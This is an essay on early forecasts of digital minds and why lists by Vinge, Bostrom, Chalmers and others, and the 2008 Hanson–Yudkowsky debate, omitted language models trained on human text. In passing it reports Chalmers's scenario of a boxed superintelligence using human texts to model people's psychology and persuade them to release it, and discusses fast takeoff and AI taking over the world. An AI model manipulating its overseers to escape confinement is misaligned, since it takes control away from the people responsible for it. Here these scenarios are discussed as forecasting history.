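# Why classic forecasts of digital minds left out learning from human text

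## Engineered minds, copied brains and systems that learn from human text

A digital mind is a mind, or a system that does the work of one, running on a computer. Researchers and futurists have spent decades forecasting how the first highly capable ones would come about. In November 2008, early in a long online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson listed the two approaches to machine intelligence that both of them thought feasible: writing the intelligence by hand as a program, and emulating real human brains (reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Developers instead built the strongest AI systems of December 2026 by first training a network to predict text, most of it written by people, and then training it in further skills.

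Other forecasters between the 1990s and the mid-2010s made longer lists, with entries for biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and networks of people and machines. None of the best-known lists included a system that becomes capable by learning to predict human-written text.

### The main terms

Writers use "digital mind" in a broad and a narrow sense. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) use it broadly, for minds "of various kinds and sophistication", some of which might be sentient. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of expert opinion, Caviola and Saad (2025) count only computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. The broad sense suits a history of forecasts better, because the forecasts mostly concerned what machines would be able to do. In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* (2011), Anna Salamon and a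 co-author likewise required a "digital intelligence" to match people at achieving goals across a wide range of environments, but not to feel anything. They excluded Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!*-playing machine, because it could solve only one narrow kind of problem.

De novo AI is machine intelligence that engineers build from algorithms, without copying any particular brain. A chess program with hand-written rules for searching and scoring positions is a narrow example. A general version would extend this approach to all of thought. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes this path as one where programmers conceive of algorithms that yield intelligence.

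Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular person's brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original (Sandberg and Bostrom, *Whole Brain Emulation*, 2008). Hanson calls the result an em. The em of a tax lawyer would know the lawyer's cases and ask after the lawyer's children. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained the principle to the science journalist John Horgan by comparing the brain to an old program that its owner wants to run on a new computer. The owner could watch the program, guess how it works and write something similar. Alternatively, the owner could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, so the program can run without anyone knowing how it works.

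A language model is a neural network (a large system of adjustable numbers, loosely modelled on connected brain cells) that developers train to assign probabilities to possible next pieces of a text. Given "The kettle has boiled, so I'll make the", a good model gives "tea" a high probability. To produce a paragraph, a computer picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

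Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this training, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of mostly human text. A model fresh from pretraining continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well produce another, because exam papers usually list one question after another. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior and skills. People may write example answers for it to copy or rate its replies, or a computer may run the code it produces and reward it when the code passes a test. The imitation route means building a capable system by training it to predict or reproduce recorded human output, chiefly text.

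Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. Forecasters disagree about how fast it would happen and how many projects would take part. One extreme is "foom", a very fast takeoff within a single project. For example, a program that can do little of note in spring might outclass the rest of the world's engineers by autumn. The other extreme is a takeoff that lasts decades and that many firms in many countries go through together.

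### Three places to get a mind's abilities

These ways of building a mind differ most in where its abilities come from. In classic de novo AI, they come from the insight of engineers, who have to understand thinking, or at least learning, well enough to write it down.

Emulation replaces that understanding with a more tedious kind of knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that an emulator needs only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. They thought it entirely possible to know every component and every interaction without any insight into how these produce intelligence. In the interview with Horgan, Hanson said emulation still lacked cheap enough computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and models of how each type of brain cell processes signals, but he expected all three within roughly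 a century.

Developers who build a system that learns by imitating human text need a training method that works at large scale, the computers to run it on, and a great deal of text, but they don't need a theory of thought or a map of the brain.

| Source of the abilities | What the builders copy | What they must understand first | What forecasters expected the result to resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
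| Engineers' insight (de novo AI) | No particular mind | How intelligence works, well enough to write algorithms for it | No one in particular; often an abstract pursuer of whatever goals its programmers set |
| A scanned brain (whole brain emulation) | The fine structure of one person's brain | How each type of brain cell processes signals | The person who supplied the brain |
| Recorded human behaviour (language model) | Patterns in what a great many people wrote | How to train a large network to predict text | The best-known lists, which omit the route, give no expectation |

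Some systems don't fit neatly into one row. Eth discusses an intermediate path, neuromorphic AI, whose builders borrow key features of the brain's architecture without copying any particular brain. Language models are even harder to place. The definition of de novo AI literally covers them, since nobody scans a brain to make one, and Eth remarks that researchers often thought of de novo AI as an extension of existing machine learning. But engineers devised only the procedure for training a language model, which learned most of what it can do from text that people wrote.

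Salamon's draft has the same difficulty. It lists four types of digital intelligence: transparent AI, whose programmers write and largely understand its code; opaque AI, whose creators cannot see how it works; whole brain emulation; and hybrids of these. A language model would count as opaque, but that label means only that the makers have trouble understanding the system. The draft's example of an opaque AI is a messy ensemble of modules written by different programming teams. Nothing in the draft would have suggested to a reader in 2011 that a machine might learn from a large collection of human text.

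Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which mimics its internal causal dynamics. Pretraining rewards a model for getting the outward results right, in this case the words on the page, regardless of the process that produces them. So a language model is closer to a simulation of human writing than to an emulation of any writer.

An experiment on simulated animals shows how far behaviour and inner workings can diverge. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly body. They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for results, to teach an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The creature walked very much like a real fly, but they judged it biologically meaningless,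 and it taught them nothing about worms or flies. Their warning concerns models of animals and does not settle what goes on inside a language model, but it does give a reason not to infer a system's inner workings from its behaviour.

### Why the source matters to a forecast

A forecaster who assumes that the first capable systems will be engineered, copied from brains or trained on human text also assumes a good deal about what they will know at the start. An emulation of a surgeon's brain would start with the surgeon's training, memories and blind spots. An engineered mind would start with whatever its programmers supplied and would have to learn the rest. A pretrained language model starts with what it has learned from people's writing, which gives it a rough grasp of nearly everything people write about often, from contract law to bread recipes, and a poor grasp of things that few people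 have described. Anyone who considered this kind of system in 2008 would have had reason to expect machines to discuss legal documents before they could do physical tasks such as folding clothes.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the minds of biological creatures as a small corner of a much larger space of possible minds. An engineered mind could come from anywhere in that space, whereas an em resembles a human mind because it is copied from a human brain. Hanson told Horgan that programmers can write a program's desires into it explicitly, but ems inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans".

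Eth based an argument about safety on this contrast. An emulation would inherit whatever compassion the scanned person had, while the makers of a de novo AI would have to specify values such as fairness or happiness in terms a machine could use, which Eth called a "Herculean task". Eth also expected the speed of takeoff to differ, since a de novo AI might improve its own code very quickly, while the messiness of the brain's design would probably slow an em down.

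A text-trained system fits neither half of that argument. It can discuss fairness at length, although no programmer defined the word for it and nobody copied a fair person's brain into it. Fluent discussion doesn't show whether the system has values of its own, or whether they match the ones it can describe.

Where a digital mind's abilities come from also affects who can build it. Hanson thought success in hand-coding would depend on "a few big and lots of little insights", and the fewer and bigger the insights, the better the chances of a small team that finds them. Eth thought advanced hardware and AI research would be enough for de novo AI, but that emulation was unlikely without nanoscale probes that could study living synapses, so its progress would also depend on neuroscience and nanotechnology. Training a language model requires large amounts of text and computing. People had already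 written the text for their own purposes and put much of it online, but the need for computing favours organisations with money.

The routes differ just as sharply in cost. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, of the cost of mapping the wiring of a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading of the traced connections would add $7–21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. Better software could greatly reduce the cost of proofreading, so the estimate is best read as reflecting the technology of 2023.

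By late 2026 biologists had complete brain maps for only a few species, among them the fruit fly. The female fly's brain has 139,255 neurons, about one five-hundredth as many as the mouse's, according to 许 (2026) in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a news report from that year's Society for Neuroscience meeting. 许 also notes that such maps show how a nervous system is organised but not how it works. When researchers released the map of the male fly's nervous system in 2026, enthusiasts posted videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" and found that most of the demonstrations with available source code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

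These costs apply only to the first copy. Further copies are cheap for any kind of digital mind because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, anyone with the hardware can reproduce software quickly and exactly. Many of the economic forecasts depend on this property, which language models share with brain emulations.

By 2025, expert opinion had moved far from Hanson's 2008 guess that emulation would come first. Caviola and Saad asked 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, which kind of digital mind would be the first to exist. The median estimates were 50% for machine learning systems, 15% for brain simulations and 20% for no digital mind ever existing. The same people rated brain simulations higher when asked which kinds could in principle have experiences, at 88% against 70% for machine learning systems. Respondents mostly explained this difference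 by pointing out that machine learning already had the funding and the working systems. Caviola and Saad asked only about conscious systems, and they caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

### Three questions about the gap

The best-known lists did not rule out learning from human text. Hanson wrote that feasible approaches "include" the two on the list, so there could be others, and labels as broad as "de novo AI" or "opaque AI" can cover a language model in hindsight. But a category does little to help planners prepare for a route just because it doesn't exclude it. It also matters whether writers outside those lists came closer to describing this route.

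Perhaps the forecasts left out learning from human text because nobody before the late 2010s had good evidence that predicting text could produce general abilities. In that case, the forecasters did about as well as anyone could. Or perhaps there was evidence in work on language and learning that they knew or could have known, and they overlooked it because of their assumptions about what a machine mind must be.

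Forecasters used the old lists, which left out learning from human text, to reason about sudden takeoffs, the difficulty of giving a machine human values, and economies of copied workers. Only some of that reasoning depends on where a mind's abilities come from, so each scenario has to be checked separately.

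## Lists of routes to superhuman minds, 1993 to 2014

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the earliest of the well-known lists in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper named four ways technology might produce an intelligence greater than any person's. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up. People might become so closely connected to their computers that they would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

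Vinge's routes place the greater intelligence in a machine, a network, a person with a machine, or a person alone. His list includes no method for making the computer intelligent and no separate entry for copying a brain. He thought that people who imagined superhuman minds usually had an AI project in mind, and that this was probably the harder route. He expected many false starts in developing AI software, but thought the hardest development problems had already been solved in humans and that engineers could build on those solutions. He called this easier approach intelligence amplification. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He based his dates mainly on the steady growth of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

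*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Bostrom, mainly argues for one route, which starts from the brain. Researchers would learn the brain's layout and learning rules from neuroscience, reproduce them in an artificial neural network, and give the network rich sensory input through cameras, microphones and touch sensors. Bostrom thought supplying the input would be easier than the other steps.

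Eleven years later, in a short essay called *Superintelligence* (a title he later reused for a book), Bostrom (2009) placed the approaches to machine intelligence on a single scale. At one end were "completely unnatural techniques" such as old-fashioned symbolic programs, and at the other was whole brain emulation, with looser imitations of the brain in between. He thought the brain-like approaches were surer to succeed eventually, because researchers could take apart the one system they already knew to be intelligent, but that an unnatural or hybrid approach might well succeed sooner. The essay also covers ways of improving individuals (drugs, genetic selection, notepads) and groups (better scientific institutions, the internet).

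### Chalmers on methods and values

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) considered four ways to reach human-level AI. Direct programming means writing the program from scratch, perhaps with a database of world knowledge. Machine learning means building an initial system and a learning algorithm that together reach human level after exposure to "the right sort of environment". Artificial evolution breeds a population of programs through variation and selection. The fourth is brain emulation. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would succeed, but he did not rule out the other three and said there might be other ways. He thought that software was the bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

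Chalmers needed these distinctions for an argument about what happens after human-level AI. He reasoned that AI above human level would soon follow if the builders had used an "extendible" method, one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but parents cannot improve the process to produce geniuses. Emulation has a similar weakness, since beyond a certain point a better emulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. Machine learning is more extendible because engineers can improve the algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers treated the enhancement of living brains separately, and suspected that it would be a first stage at best, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may limit improvement.

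He also divided AI into human-based and non-human-based kinds. A human-based system is an extended human or an emulation of one. It would probably have the same basic values as its source, including flaws that people at least understand well. The builders of any other AI would have to instil values in it. If they programmed it directly, they might write the values into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. If they used learning or evolution, they could control its values only indirectly, through the starting state, the algorithm and the actions they chose to reward.

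Salamon's 2011 draft, an early version of a chapter she and Luke Muehlhauser published in 2012, used yet another principle. Its four types differ mainly in how well their makers understand them.

### Bostrom's five paths

The fullest list is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience. Its second chapter covers artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, enhanced biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom ranks these routes and gives his reasons.

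Nick Bostrom thought AI might plausibly arrive before brain emulation, though he could not tell how long it would take or what obstacles it would face. Emulation also had some chance of arriving first. He saw a strong case that it would eventually succeed, because it needed mainly incremental advances in technology and no theoretical breakthrough. Even if emulation progressed rapidly, however, he thought AI would probably still come first, because engineers would learn enough from partial emulations to build brain-inspired AI before anyone finished a complete copy of a brain. He was confident that emulation would not succeed within fifteen years, but he was not confident of the same for AI, since somebody might in principle write the decisive program on an ordinary personal computer, though this was unlikely.

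Biological enhancement was clearly feasible but slow. Bostrom estimated that choosing the better of two embryos would raise a child's IQ by at most about 4 points, and choosing the best of a hundred by at most about 19. Much larger gains might come from iterated embryo selection, in which technicians turn stem cells from the chosen embryos into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Ten generations of selection might take only a few years, but the children would still need two decades to grow up. He expected no significant effect on society before the middle of the century, and at best a weak form of superintelligence after that.

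Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were an unlikely source of superintelligence. Surgery carries risks, and the eye already delivers nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain. Human thought is limited by how fast the brain makes sense of its input, and an implant that fixed this would have to replace almost all of the brain. He expected networks and organisations mostly to help people solve problems, including how to develop the other routes. Vinge had suggested that the internet might wake up, but Bostrom thought the more plausible versions of this idea involved years of deliberate engineering and so counted as AI.

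In the same year he wrote a shorter list for a general audience, in an article for The Conversation, and divided the field quite differently. He split AI into three paths: brain-inspired design, pure mathematics, and brute computing force. He preferred the mathematical path because it would force programmers to understand what they were doing. The list still included emulation, and it ended with a proposal to enhance humans first so that more competent people would oversee the other paths.

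| List | Routes | What separates the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superintelligent computers; networks with their users; close human-computer interfaces; biological improvement | Where the greater intelligence sits |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Neural networks modelled on the brain | One main route |
| Bostrom, 2009 | Unnatural techniques; brain-inspired designs; emulation; also better brains and better institutions | For machines, likeness to the brain |
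| Chalmers, 2010 | Direct programming; machine learning; artificial evolution; emulation; separately, brain enhancement | Method of construction |
| Salamon's draft, 2011 | Transparent AI; opaque AI; emulation; hybrids | How well the makers understand the system |
| Bostrom, 2014 (book) | AI; emulation; biological cognition; brain-computer interfaces; networks and organisations | What people build or improve |
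| Bostrom, 2014 (The Conversation) | Brain-inspired design; mathematics; brute force; emulation; enhanced humans first | How far insight, copying or computing power does the work |

### How emulation would work, and how far it has come

Most of these lists include emulation, which had the most detailed engineering plan of any route. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap set out the technology it would need, and Bostrom describes the process in three steps in his book.

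The first step is scanning. Technicians preserve a brain after death, perhaps by turning the tissue into a kind of glass, then cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of electron microscopes. The second step is interpretation, in which software traces the nerve fibres from slice to slice, builds a three-dimensional map of the network, and matches its cells and connections to mathematical models from a library of known types. Finally, a powerful computer runs the combined model, which also needs a simulated or robotic body to give it something to perceive and act on.

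The computing power required depends on how much biological detail matters, and the roadmap makes finding this out a separate milestone. In Bostrom's book, an extremely simple model of a single neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard description of the cell's electrical behaviour, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide the cell into many compartments take a thousand to ten thousand times more than Hodgkin–Huxley. A brain of just under 100 billion neurons would therefore need roughly 10^14 operations per second for the simplest model, 10^17 for Hodgkin–Huxley, and 10^20 to 10^21 for the most detailed. The world's fastest supercomputer in September 2013, China's Tianhe-2, reached about 3.4 × 10^16. On processing speed alone, it could have run about 300 copies of the simplest version, but it was at least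 several thousand times too slow for the most detailed. Memory and communication between processors would add to the demands.

With excellent scanners and unlimited computing power, engineers could in principle simulate the brain's physics while knowing almost nothing about neurons. The worse their equipment, the more they must know about which details they can leave out.

Bostrom distinguished three degrees of success in emulation. A high-fidelity emulation keeps the person's knowledge, skills and values. A distorted one can do most of the same intellectual work but has some inhuman dispositions. A generic one is something like an infant, able to learn but with none of the adult's memories. He thought the first emulation built would probably be one of the lower grades, but forecasters who treat emulation as the safe and familiar route mostly assume the high-fidelity kind.

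*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimated that the necessary capabilities might exist around mid-century, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Researchers would work up from the roundworm through the honeybee, mouse and monkey to the human. A wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists have had the complete map of the roundworm's 302 neurons since the mid-1980s, but in 2014 they still lacked data on how strong the connections were and which ones excite or inhibit.

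The main obstacle is still a lack of experimental data of this kind, not hardware or algorithms, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The report reviewed twenty years of progress and found that nobody had recorded the whole brain of any organism at the resolution of single neurons. It also estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* accordingly lists recording brain activity as the first required capability, ahead of reconstructing the wiring and modelling the result.

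They are more hopeful about small animals. For brains of under a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and bees, they consider a faithful model increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade and for at most a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article about the same report, puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". Counted from 2025, that is close to the roadmap's mid-century date or somewhat after it. The fly videos of 2026 that Mineault examined do not bring human emulation any nearer. So emulation has not obviously fallen behind its own schedule, but AI has advanced much faster.

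### Whether "AI" already covered language models

Defenders of the old lists can reasonably reply that the lists left nothing out, since language models are a kind of AI and all the lists included AI.

Chalmers and Bostrom both left room for learning from human text. Chalmers listed machine learning as a separate route, and a large body of text can count as the "environment" to which a learning system is exposed. Bostrom wrote in his book that any generally intelligent system would need a capacity to learn as part of its core design. He traced the idea to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to build a program like a child's mind and give it "an appropriate course of education" instead of trying to program an adult mind. Bostrom described such a child machine as having a relatively fixed architecture that develops by accumulating content. This fairly describes a language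 model in pretraining, which learns more while the network's layout stays the same.

The brute-force path that Bostrom described in The Conversation also comes close to learning from human text. He wrote that massive amounts of hardware could to some extent replace deep mathematical insight. He disliked this path because builders might succeed without fully understanding what they had built. Much of this applies to language models, but his main example was genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution. He also mentioned AIXI, a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent that would need physically impossible amounts of computing.

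So the lists did include the category. One can still object that "AI" was too broad a label to be much use, especially given how much detail other topics received. Bostrom's book compares six schemes for selecting embryos and breaks emulation down into some twenty capabilities. Its treatment of AI is also detailed in places. It calculates that rerunning the evolution of nervous systems on a computer would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second for a year, which would be out of reach even after another century of hardware growth at the usual pace. But it doesn't give comparable attention to what a learning machine would learn from. None of the principles in the table concerns the training material, which is what distinguishes a language model from other learning machines.

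The stronger criticism is that the lists described AI with properties that text-trained systems turned out not to have, or to have only in part. One such property is that the builders must supply the goals. Bostrom saw no reason to expect love, hate or pride in a typical AI, because programmers would have to make a deliberate and expensive effort to recreate them, and he thought most AIs would be extremely alien. But human writing is full of these feelings, and a model that learns to predict it picks up at least the way people express them, without anyone having to program them. The mismatch is only partial, because expressing a feeling is different from being motivated by it, and post-training is itself a deliberate and expensive effort to shape how a model behaves. Chalmers's account fits text-trained systems better, because he saw that builders do not directly control the final state of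 a learning system.

What Bostrom called a seed AI, a program that improves its own design, would also acquire abilities in a different order from a pretrained model. He moved quickly from the child machine to the seed AI, and used the latter in his account of an intelligence explosion. A seed AI might start out below human level in most respects but with a special talent for coding and AI research, then gain general superiority by rewriting itself. Attempts to build one might fail almost completely until the last component was in place. Broad knowledge of the world comes late in this account, whereas pretraining supplies it at the beginning, in a system that may be poor at improving anything. This criticism applies less to the child machine, which also gathers its content early.

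Language models are harder to classify by their likeness to people. Under Chalmers's definitions, a language model is non-human-based, since it is neither an extended human nor an emulation of one. Being built from "neural networks" does not make it an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) warns that modern AI architectures are fundamentally different, despite the similar terms. But Chalmers drew the distinction on the grounds that human-based systems would be more familiar and would inherit values from a human source. A system trained on the writing of millions of people has a human source of a sort, though it is not a copy of any one person, so neither of his categories describes it well.

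The main text of Bostrom's chapter on the five paths does not discuss learning from human writing under any heading. The nearest thing is Turing's course of education, but Bostrom does not say what a machine would study. Later, writing about brain implants, he notes that computers can download "libraries with millions of books and articles" in seconds, but only to ask whether people could download knowledge in the same way. He answers that taking in data is easy and extracting meaning from it is hard. He does not ask whether a machine could learn to extract the meaning from those libraries. In the pages on networks, he predicts that surveillance and social media will amass vast amounts of information about human behaviour. He expects automated analysis of it to have many uses, "sinister as well as benign", but does not mention using it to make a machine generally intelligent.

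Chalmers mentions human writing twice, once in a list of records from which a future superintelligence might rebuild a dead person, and once in a warning. He wanted developers to create early AI inside a simulated world, where they could study it before giving it any access to the real one. He warned that a superintelligence in such a world could easily model much of our psychology if it had access to human texts, and then get people to let it out. He conceded that perfect isolation was impossible, but still advised builders to keep information about humans away from their early systems as far as they could, which would have ruled out pretraining a language model. He saw human text as something a machine already far beyond us might exploit, and did not consider that a machine might become capable by reading it.

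## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Two years before Chalmers's paper, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about how much human knowledge a machine would need. They argued mostly in posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, in November and December 2008. In 2011 they debated live at Jane Street, a trading firm. Their 2013 book contains both exchanges.

In an early post called "Setting the Stage", Hanson named hand-coding and emulation as feasible approaches to machine intelligence. He thought he and Yudkowsky also agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. They differed modestly over which approach would succeed first. Yudkowsky expected AI to come first, while Hanson guessed that emulation would. Hanson thought trends pointed to emulation in about two to six decades (2028 to 2068),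 and most of the older AI researchers he knew of thought hand-coded AI was many decades away.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about foom, the idea that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. Yudkowsky expected the change to take weeks or hours, though he said his argument would still hold if it took two years.

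The chance of foom depends on how much of a machine's ability comes from a few deep insights, which a small team might find, and how much comes from a huge stock of accumulated detail.

### Content against architecture

Hanson called these two sources architecture and content. A system's architecture consists of its most important and least modular features, and its content consists of its many small, modular ones. At Jane Street, he illustrated the difference with New York. Planners could easily design a city with better streets and subways and build it in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes mainly from the many people doing particular things in it. For Hanson, a mind's content includes facts, such as the capital of France, and anything else that helps the mind direct its attention well.

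Hanson did some rough arithmetic on foom. If a project found twenty deep insights in a row, and each doubled the power of its AI, they would multiply its power by 2^20, or about a million. Hanson thought an AI would need far more than that to take over the world. The world has close to 10^10 people, so the AI would have to be something like ten billion times as capable as one person. Even if it started at human level, it would need about 33 doublings, and Hanson assumed it would start well below that. In nine years as a computer researcher, he had seen endless rearrangements of a few old architectural ideas, in systems "starved for content", but no comparable run of discoveries.

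Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have nearly the same brain areas, and they separated only about five million years ago, too short a time for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Yet a fairly small change in the design produced a species that does science, and no amount of teaching turns a chimpanzee into a scientist. He thought that a few more such changes might produce a very large gain in ability. He guessed that AI still needed about ten insights, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred.

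Hanson attributed the same history to culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so knowledge accumulated across generations without genetic change. He argued that if a group of people with somewhat better brains went off to live in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we would have vastly more knowledge and practices to draw on.

I expect a reader today to notice how close this idea comes to a theory of language models, since in it each new mind gets most of its abilities through language.

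Hanson concluded instead that someone would have to give machines the same stock of knowledge. He thought the most promising project was one whose staff typed that knowledge in.

### Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense

Hanson took much of his case from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could modify its own methods. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. But Eurisko's improvement slowed and stopped. Lenat decided it had learned slowly because it knew so little, and he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand.

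Cyc's staff enter facts in a formal language. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the whole debate by the blogger 1a3orn, gives the example of Bob, an engineer. The relation "works as" links an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers, and a program called an inference engine combines such facts into long chains of proof. By 2023 the company behind Cyc was advertising 25 million axioms.

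In the plan's second stage, once people had coded enough knowledge by hand, Lenat expected to be able to build systems that were good at asking questions, reading and learning for themselves. The systems would therefore need common sense before they could learn by reading. Language models instead pick up whatever common sense they have from text.

Hanson admired Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and thought that serious AI projects would want to import its contents. He didn't think it would produce human-level AI soon, because it still held only a small fraction of what people know. Yudkowsky thought it held almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless code to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play just as well. Cyc might still count and check simple logic, but nothing would connect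 its symbol for "engineer" with actual engineers.

Hanson objected that the same replacement would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it was a poor test of the knowledge conversation requires. He added that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability for AI researchers to pursue first.

A reader of the blog made a subtler objection, borrowed from cryptography. A coded message can have many possible meanings when it is short, but only one when it is long enough. Similarly, a scrambled sentence that puts one unknown thing on another could be about a cat on a mat or a dog on a sofa. If the system also describes the shape of the first thing's pupils, that rules out a dog, and enough such statements may leave only one reading. The reader warned that finding it could take enormous computing power. Language models start from a similar position,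 since they receive each piece of text as an arbitrary number and have to learn from people's usage how the pieces relate.

### The question about Wikipedia

The comments under Hanson's post on Cyc also contain the debate's most direct discussion of learning from text. A reader called Marcello doubted that information counts as knowledge without a mind that can use it, and argued that information was easy to get but hard to process. As an example, Marcello noted that hundreds of books could help a keen player become a strong amateur at the board game Go, but nobody had managed to write a program that played at that level.

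Hanson replied that anyone who hoped for AIs that could read human writing should hope even more for AIs that could use Cyc, because Cyc was more structured and easier to parse. He expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use "random human writings". Another reader did not take this for granted. A third asked the doubter whether they meant that an AI in a hard takeoff would ignore curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, then Google Books and the open web, but nobody seems to have answered.

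That reader had identified much of the material that developers later used, but imagined an AI reading it after takeoff had begun. Yudkowsky described a similar scenario at Jane Street, in which a small team finds the key insights and builds an AI. The AI then takes a great deal of information off the internet because it can already understand what it reads. He said it wouldn't have to go through college, since it could cheat and download what it needed. He expected a machine to learn from the web, but only after its architecture had made it intelligent, whereas pretraining uses the web to produce a model's abilities.

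Hanson saw more clearly than Yudkowsky that machines would need human knowledge from the start. He told the audience that machines were "way, way behind us" and would somehow have to get what was in our heads. In 2008 he had told Yudkowsky that an AI's builders would need a way to inherit much of the content humans had accumulated. But the ways he discussed were hand-coding and brain emulation, and he thought emulation was more likely. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

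Yudkowsky asked whether that wasn't roughly what happens to a baby. Hanson agreed that babies receive raw data, but said they are also born with expectations about which patterns matter, and that parents direct their attention and "just tell them lots of stuff too". Yudkowsky replied that he pictured an AI in much the same way, but with fewer built-in expectations. Together they had nearly described a general-purpose system that learns from what people tell it, but neither developed the idea further.

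Yudkowsky also distrusted neural networks, the technology that would make learning from human text work. In a post called "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", he recalled telling an acquaintance that he was "emphatically not" using them. He then listed five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. He granted that two of the others, copying the brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually, but he didn't grant this for neural networks. Part of his objection was about safety, and the later success of neural networks doesn't answer it. He argued that people who don't know how their AI works cannot predict what it will do.

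### What language models take from each side

Language models fit Hanson's view of content, and developers put a lot of work into choosing the training text. 1a3orn notes that Google's 2023 paper on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 authors for the data, more than for the architecture. How the models absorb this content is closer to Yudkowsky's view. A single general learning method covers law, cookery and programming, and nobody enters the facts one at a time. Yudkowsky had written that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things rather than knowing them, and that a machine that could do a demanding job such as biology research would be able to learn many others.

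Hanson's view of computing power held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky estimated in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human if someone knew how to write it. He also expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person does. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough for researchers to apply old methods more vigorously. He cited an essay by the computer scientist Peter Norvig on how large amounts of data had worked better than elegant theories of language, and he predicted that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". Developers later built language models in much this way, although Hanson expected the content to come from many small contributions that people would have to fit together.

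Yudkowsky later said that AI depends on huge amounts of computing because of its researchers' limits, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, but a forecaster has to predict what actual researchers will do, and a claim about what better ones could have done does little to help.

Hanson's "pure fantasy" remark is harder to judge. A web page is raw data because nobody has translated it into a form designed for machines, but it is also full of the content Hanson thought a mind would need, because a person wrote it. He was wrong if he meant that a general learner could not learn such content from ordinary text. If he meant only that a clever architecture would not get far without human content, language models are evidence for his view.

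### Whether AIs could share what they learn

The two men also disagreed about whether one AI could use what another had learned. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI researchers in 2008 could not buy a standard package of learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. Each project had its own architecture and did its own learning. Even two AIs with the same code would form separate concepts on first seeing an apple, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He expected the same barrier to keep improvements in one AI's code from spreading to others. This supported his case for foom, because a project that pulled ahead would keep its gains.

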